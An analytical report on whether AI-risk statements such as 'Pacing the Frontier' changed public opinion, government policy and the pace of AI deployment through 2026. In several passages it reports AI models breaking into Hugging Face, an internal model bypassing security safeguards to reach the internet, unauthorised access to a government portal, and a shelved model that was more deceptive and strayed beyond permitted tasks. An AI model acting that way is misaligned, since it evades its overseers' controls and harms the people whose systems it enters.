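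Polls from autumn 2026 produced higher numbers. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Both polls followed the Hugging Face break-in, *Pacing the Frontier* and further warnings from the industry. It's easier to agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than to say one is concerned about it ending the human race, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the YouGov table.

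In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's events don't seem to have altered that expectation much, though they may have affected fears about survival.

### How wording and sponsors affect the numbers

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll of 2,000 US adults three days before its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute highlighted that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a Transformer article which discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher, reports that only 30% said "never", while 34% would allow development once it was confirmed that people could control the AI and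 make it safe.

The two added together are a fair measure of support for a ban until safety is established, which is close to what the statement asks for, but a misleading measure of support for a permanent ban. The survey ended more than two weeks before the statement came out, so it shows that many people already agreed with the signers but does not show that the signers had persuaded them.

The institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", an unfavourable description that an AI company would have worded differently. In its full analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. These shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both.

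People answer differently when they have to choose among several options. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A supporter of a pause could therefore accurately quote the institute's figure of nearly two-thirds, while an opponent could accurately quote Quinnipiac's 30%.

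In a YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, another campaigning organisation, 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. That is more than twice the 30% who chose "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll. The two polls were about two years apart and sampled different groups. The Future of Life Institute's poll also offered the option of waiting for proof of safety, which many of those who supported "preventing" superintelligence might have chosen.

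### How far experts agree with the signers

Field's survey is also useful for judging how typical the signers are. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and many of these experts could probably have signed the CAIS statement.

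Opinions varied a lot by job. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strongly agreeing that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The industry figure comes from fewer than 20 people, so it is weak evidence about company staff in general. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer the email.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Some 63% of the experts had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Being worried already could also lead people to read more about safety.

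Other surveys also show wide disagreement. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common picks were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked at random, each area would have got 12.5%, so even the top area was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

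## Do the statements change what governments do?

A statement can affect policy without changing public opinion much, because officials also read the news. Governments took notable steps on AI within a few months of the 2023 statements, and again after *Pacing the Frontier*. The best evidence of influence is from Britain, where the prime minister quoted the CAIS sentence on extinction in a major speech in 2023. In 2026 the US government mostly responded to AI systems that had broken into other people's computers, and none of its main measures was what the July signers had asked for.

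### How to recognise influence

The most direct evidence that a statement influenced a government is an official citing it. The citation shows that the statement reached somebody with power, but politicians also quote experts to justify decisions they have already made.

Another clue that a statement influenced a government is an official text that repeats its wording or one of its more unusual ideas. A shared word is weak evidence by itself. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Future of Life Institute had published its call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier, but its signers used the word to mean AI far beyond human ability. Trump disliked the term "AI", and his replacement also covers ordinary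 chatbots.

Timing can rule out influence, since a statement can't cause an earlier decision, but it is much weaker evidence that influence occurred. If a government makes important AI announcements at random times, once every two months on average, the chance of at least one in the two months after any given date is about 63% (1 − *e*⁻¹), whether or not anyone publishes a statement that day.

Something other than a public statement may better explain a policy, such as a popular new product, an accident or a private meeting. The policy's content can help identify the cause. A government reacting to a break-in will probably work on security, while one reacting to a call for slower progress will probably address the pace of AI development. This comparison is hard to make for the CAIS statement because its signers requested nothing specific, so almost any AI policy could be counted as a success.

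### The measures of 2023

No leading lab paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signers wanted if the labs refused. Some later policies resembled the signers' smaller requests.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The pause letter's signers had also wanted outside audits and watermarks. But these were common proposals at the time, and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, almost four weeks before the CAIS sentence appeared.

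President Biden's executive order of 30 October more closely matches a request in the pause letter. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, several times the outside estimates for GPT-4, and to share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The letter had specifically asked for tracking of "large pools of computational capability", but policy researchers had been discussing the same idea for years, so Biden's staff could have found it without the letter.

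Biden's executive order on AI does not mention extinction, and he had other reasons to worry about the technology. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president plenty more to be concerned about.

The British case is stronger. The day after the CAIS sentence came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". A week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. On 26 October, six days before the summit opened, he quoted the sentence in a speech announcing a national AI Safety Institute. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

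Sunak was already moving in this direction. In April, his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and their joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. All three signed the CAIS sentence, which came out six days later. They could have influenced Sunak in private without any public statement. The sentence probably made it easier for him to defend a summit on extreme risks, but it is unlikely to have given him the idea.

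The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or agree on any binding limits.

### What survived the change of administration

Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirements, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

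The administration set out its approach that July in a plan called *Winning the Race*, whose stated goal was global dominance in AI. According to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, the plan applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

Some of the 2023 work survived in a different form. The United States and Britain kept their AI safety institutes but dropped "safety" from the names, renaming them the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute. Nobody formally cancelled the companies' voluntary commitments, but they had never been legally binding. Even if the 2023 statements helped bring about Biden's order, the effect on American rules lasted less than 15 months.

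### First responses to *Pacing the Frontier*

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a related bill followed in August. His endorsement is direct evidence that the statement reached a lawmaker, but he is one of 435 members of the House, and a bill has no legal force until it becomes law.

The most detailed follow-up came from one of the signers. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which borrows the statement's key phrase and links to it. Amodei proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

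1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier AI company would admit these outside assessors on a continuing basis. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
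3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators matter to the whole plan because without them a company could promise to slow down and secretly carry on. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He wants companies to take enough time to align and protect each model rather than stop training, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

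He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can observe the problems they need to fix.

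Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed warnings about AI risk at first. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

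On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Zuckerberg had signed none of the main public statements on AI risk, so the accord had a broader range of company heads than those statements did.

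It has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. This team confirms that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
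3. An outside auditor or evaluator, independent of the company, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

If a model tried to break out of a test, the internal controls should catch it. If they failed, the checking team or the auditor should notice, and the board should have the authority to make managers act. The weak point is that all four layers depend on the company, which takes part voluntarily, and the accord provides no penalty if the board ignores an auditor's unfavorable report.

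The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signers accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

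Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the Biden White House in 2023, including one about outside testing. The 2026 accord adds a role for company boards and a clause about models that hack, but no means of enforcement.

Amodei later wrote that the accord's signers had advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. The steps are only partly similar, because an outside auditor might visit once a year and read the documents the company provides, while an embedded evaluator works alongside employees and can see a training run as it happens. The difference would matter a great deal in verifying a slowdown.

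### The incident channel with China

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI", though the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

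Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, a hotline for preventing accidental nuclear war. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. For example, the announcement did not say whether the US government would have to report that an American model had broken into a Chinese bank, or would have to do so only if the bank noticed.

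The channel seems to owe more to trade negotiators than to the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The US side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. The AI channel was therefore part of a wider effort to stop accidents from turning into conflicts.

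Even the talks weren't entirely new. Both governments announced when the "next exchange" would take place, which implies an earlier one. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, under Biden.

The agreement seemed small to some of the people involved. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". On 11 November, Bessent still hoped to use a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen to build the notification channel with China and exchange ideas about testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

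Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase doesn't commit either country to anything specific. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a rival cause

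OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* a week later. Any government action in August or September closely followed both events, so timing can't distinguish their effects.

The content of the measures is more useful. The next table compares it with each part of the July request.

| What the signers asked for | White House Accord | US–China dialogue and incident channel |
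|---|---|---|
| Support from the US government | Trump signed it but created no requirements | Yes |
| An international effort | No, all six companies are American | Yes, with China |
| Tools for pacing | No, though outside auditors could become one | No, only talks and incident reports |
| Attention to automated AI research | No | No |

The accord includes a clause about models that hack or enter systems without permission, but it doesn't address the pace of research. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and Mascellino connects the clause to those disclosures. Basu likewise describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. A channel for reporting incidents also makes more sense as a response to incidents than to a request for tools to control the pace of research.

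The break-in also influenced at least one signatory of the statement, Amodei, who gives two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. The first is that AI has been helping to build its successors and has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing damage he estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement he signed, as a reason.

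There were other pressures. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* traces the public alarm before the summit to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race to superintelligence. It also mentions an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Altman, Musk and Amodei called for stricter regulation after Coxon left.

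The statement could still have had an indirect effect. Officials could learn from a break-in that something was wrong, but not what to do about it, and more than a thousand insiders had just proposed one response. If officials had followed that proposal, the accord would probably contain at least a promise to study pacing. It doesn't, which suggests that the government acted mostly because of the incidents, and that the statement's influence was small or has yet to appear.

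### Officials who prefer self-policing

Some Trump administration officials oppose the kind of agreement that the requested international effort might lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. According to Stan, the US had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks an international agreement on enforceable limits, so it faces the same opposition.

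Inside the United States, the administration relies on AI companies to police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the accord Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Huang gave a commercial reason this could work, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". A company whose models hack strangers will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to be careful.

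That argument is reasonable for accidents that customers can see, but weaker for the danger the July signers described, in which each company knows that racing is risky but fears falling behind. If each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same (a stag hunt), regular meetings and outside audits could build that trust. If each would gain by racing whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), they need an enforced penalty, and the accord has none. Sacks can fairly point out that six competitors have agreed on common controls, which is more than the public statements achieved, but those controls wouldn't stop any of them from going faster.

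### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, the industry sent Washington another joint text, a letter led by Microsoft called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies and organisations among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The US government had recently restricted some model releases, and he reads the letter as an attempt to stop it from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds.

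The signers argue that closed models aren't automatically safe. Thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few companies control all the best models, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and build protections. The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support, since a model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the damage.

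The signers also defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. They call it a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei warned that criminals could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States.

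One can consistently support both open weights and the July request, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. But if the leading companies slowed down, others could use open weights and distillation to catch up, which would put pressure on the leaders to speed up again. Any pacing agreement would have to deal with developers who never joined it.

The open-weights signers had the easier task because they mostly wanted the government not to restrict open models. The administration's 2025 plan already encouraged these models, so if the government continues to allow them, that will be poor evidence that the letter worked.

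### Amodei's principles for legislation

By November Amodei had decided that voluntary steps were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a possible law with five elements:

- risk assessments that companies must carry out
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent fully automated AI research
- pacing the frontier of AI more generally

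The first three would turn parts of the September accord, and of Amodei's own earlier proposal, into legal duties. The speed limits and the pacing rule, which are the parts that address the July request, go much further. Amodei still considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei also takes a position on two disputes that could decide whether such a law helps. On preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making their own rules, he wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. On liability, he argues that a company that follows the law should still have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

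Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on the most capable models. He considers liability vital but insufficient, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and so liability doesn't give it a strong enough reason to be careful.

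Amodei supports three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to answer the objection that China would overtake a slower United States. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also praised the White House for setting up the incident channel. But Kratsios wants to keep talks with China from becoming governance, and Trump wants to leave regulation as it is, so the administration has so far accepted the parts of Amodei's programme that require the fewest concessions.

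## Do the statements slow or speed deployment?

No major AI company stopped training after the pause letter of March 2023, and AI has advanced faster since then than before. Several companies held back models in 2026, but government restrictions, test results and misbehaving models explain most of those delays better than any public statement does. The warnings may still have made the pace slightly faster or slower.

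### How a warning could change the pace

A warning slows deployment when it reaches somebody who can delay a release. A legislature might require safety tests before a launch. A bank might wait for an audit before it buys an AI system. Inside a company, a safety team that wants to hold back a model has a stronger case if the chief executive has already said publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

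New laws have done little to slow deployment so far. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Customers may even discourage delays. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes Anthropic's business customers as relying on predictable release schedules. There is more evidence that stricter standards inside companies slow deployment, since both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models for safety reasons in autumn 2026.

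Warnings can also speed deployment by advertising how powerful AI is. An investor who hears that AI could outthink humanity may conclude that it will be very profitable. Warnings can attract founders too. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Altman credited him with getting people interested, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but warnings could plausibly have this effect, because people who think AI will decide humanity's future have a strong reason to work on it.

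A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. Some of those recruits presumably went on to make the company's models more capable.

Warnings about a dangerous technology can persuade a government to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American bomb programme. Recent warnings about AI often include a similar reason to hurry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.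 An official could take either argument as a reason to go faster. But the Trump administration already wanted to win a race with China, and probably would have without prompting from AI executives.

### What share prices can show

If warnings attract investors, share prices might rise after them. Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's price change on the day of some news with the change they would expect without the news. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 2% and the share rises 10% on the day of a warning, economists would expect a 3% rise anyway, and the other 7 percentage points might be due to the warning.

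Share prices are a poor way to measure the effect of the 2023 statements. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shares, and Google and Microsoft earned most of their money outside AI. Nvidia, which makes the chips, was the most direct bet on AI, and its market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the CAIS statement on extinction risk came out. But Nvidia had published an unusually high sales forecast six days earlier, which explains the rise.

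Funding is also hard to interpret. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before the pause letter, and ChatGPT's popularity gave investors plenty of reason to put money into AI that year.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a clearer case, though it combined a warning with a delay. Amodei said that morning that the company had postponed training its next model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they closed up 15.9%, at $106.45.

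Nolan mentions a possible explanation other than investors rewarding caution. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts were dismissive, but investors might have taken them as a sign of a very capable unreleased model. The shares had also traded for only six days before the announcement, too short a time to establish how they normally move.

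The rise at least shows that the delay didn't drive investors away. A higher share price gives Anthropic no immediate cash, and the company had just raised $81 billion by selling shares. But a higher price lets it raise more money from future share sales and makes pay in shares more attractive to recruits. A company could therefore delay one model for safety reasons and end up with more money for the next.

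### After the pause letter

The pause the letter's signers wanted would have lasted until about late September 2023. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) says Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI.

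OpenAI came closest to doing what the signers wanted, but not because of the letter. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that it was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety questions.

AI progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought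 that help from AI was much of the reason.

Model releases continued in 2026. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Companies also used far more computing power and served far more people. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, and AI use kept growing after that.

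The signers didn't get their pause, but this record doesn't prove that the letter had no effect, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models had been improving by 8 points a year, and that new training methods would have raised this to 16. If warnings made companies a little more careful and cut it to 15, the warnings would have removed about 6% of the progress. An observer would still see the pace nearly double and might conclude that companies had ignored the warnings.

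Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out. A statement might lead one company to test its models for another month and an investor to fund a new competitor. Some effects take years. An employee might have joined a safety team after reading the CAIS statement in 2023, and that team might have held back a model in 2026. Such an effect on deployment would be real but hard to trace.

### The holds of 2026

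In 2026 AI companies did hold back models, several times. The next table lists the main cases.

| What stopped or slowed | When | Who decided | Known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Early summer | US government | Export controls |
| Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Early summer | US government | Abilities similar to those of the restricted Anthropic models |
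| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | September | OpenAI | A model got around security safeguards and reached the internet |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January | Anthropic | The company wanted better security and alignment |

The government restrictions came first. Nolan reported in late July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few rules and little openness. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

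*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, too late to have caused any of this. Nolan suggests that its careful, slightly vague wording was perhaps a response to the political climate, so the influence may even have gone the other way. Earlier warnings could have made officials more nervous about AI in general, but their concern about GPT-5.6 was what that particular model could do, which they could learn from tests.

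OpenAI paused training in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. The decision is the clearest example of an internal standard stopping a release. But OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon after, in November.

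Some of the people who issued public warnings also made private decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In early September he urged "extreme caution" and wrote that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). OpenAI paused its training the same month. A chief scientist sees alarming results before the public does, and those results could lead him both to issue a warning and to support a delay, so the timing does not show that his warning caused the pause.

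Anthropic's delay has the most plausible link to the statements. Amodei said that no incident prompted it. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and used that phrase in the titles of two essays. He had publicly told the whole industry to slow down, so he would have looked insincere if Anthropic had continued at full speed. A public warning can thus put pressure on the person who makes it to slow down, even if nobody else responds.

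Anthropic was under other pressure too. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and days later more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Nolan thinks Amodei's essay was partly meant to address such concerns. Unlike the main statements, the coalition's names a single company, which makes it harder for that company to agree in principle and leave the work to others. But Amodei does not give the statement as a reason, and his essay came out too soon afterwards for outsiders to separate the statement's influence from that of the protests, the resignations or METR's report.

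StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and some readers doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are better placed to settle the question than either commenter.

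Besides postponing one training run, the company is moving over 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to alignment, security and related work, on top of dozens it moved earlier. Amodei also disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model pending more tests. The release pause affected deployment most directly, because the model whose training was postponed was far from ready for customers.

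### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds 6–12 months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, sees much less benefit in the delay. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

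Both claims can be true because they are about different things. Amodei is talking about competition, where a company that starts six weeks late may lose customers to a rival. Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends more on how fast research advances than on when one model begins training. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments with existing models during the delay.

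Going without the next model for six weeks can set research back by only a few days. If that model would make research 5% faster, a 42-day wait would set research back by 42 × 0.05, or about two days. The 5% is invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

Amodei accepts part of this, saying in a footnote that the continuing research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". That could still be consistent with a loss of two or three days. The next model could arrive four weeks late, while a later and more dangerous one arrives almost on time because the research behind it hardly slowed.

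Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated what this would achieve. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

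| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later (Lifland). Superintelligence arrives 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later (Lifland) |
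| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to each new model. The delay is still smaller than one might expect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians from very wide ranges. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing could gain an extra year or two. If the estimates are roughly right, his measures fall well short of that, since 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal.

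### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to control the pace of AI development, and in November OpenAI suggested one. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to their models' capabilities and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what the models do. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

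They proposed that the limits on how much smarter than people AI can become should change over time, as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind.

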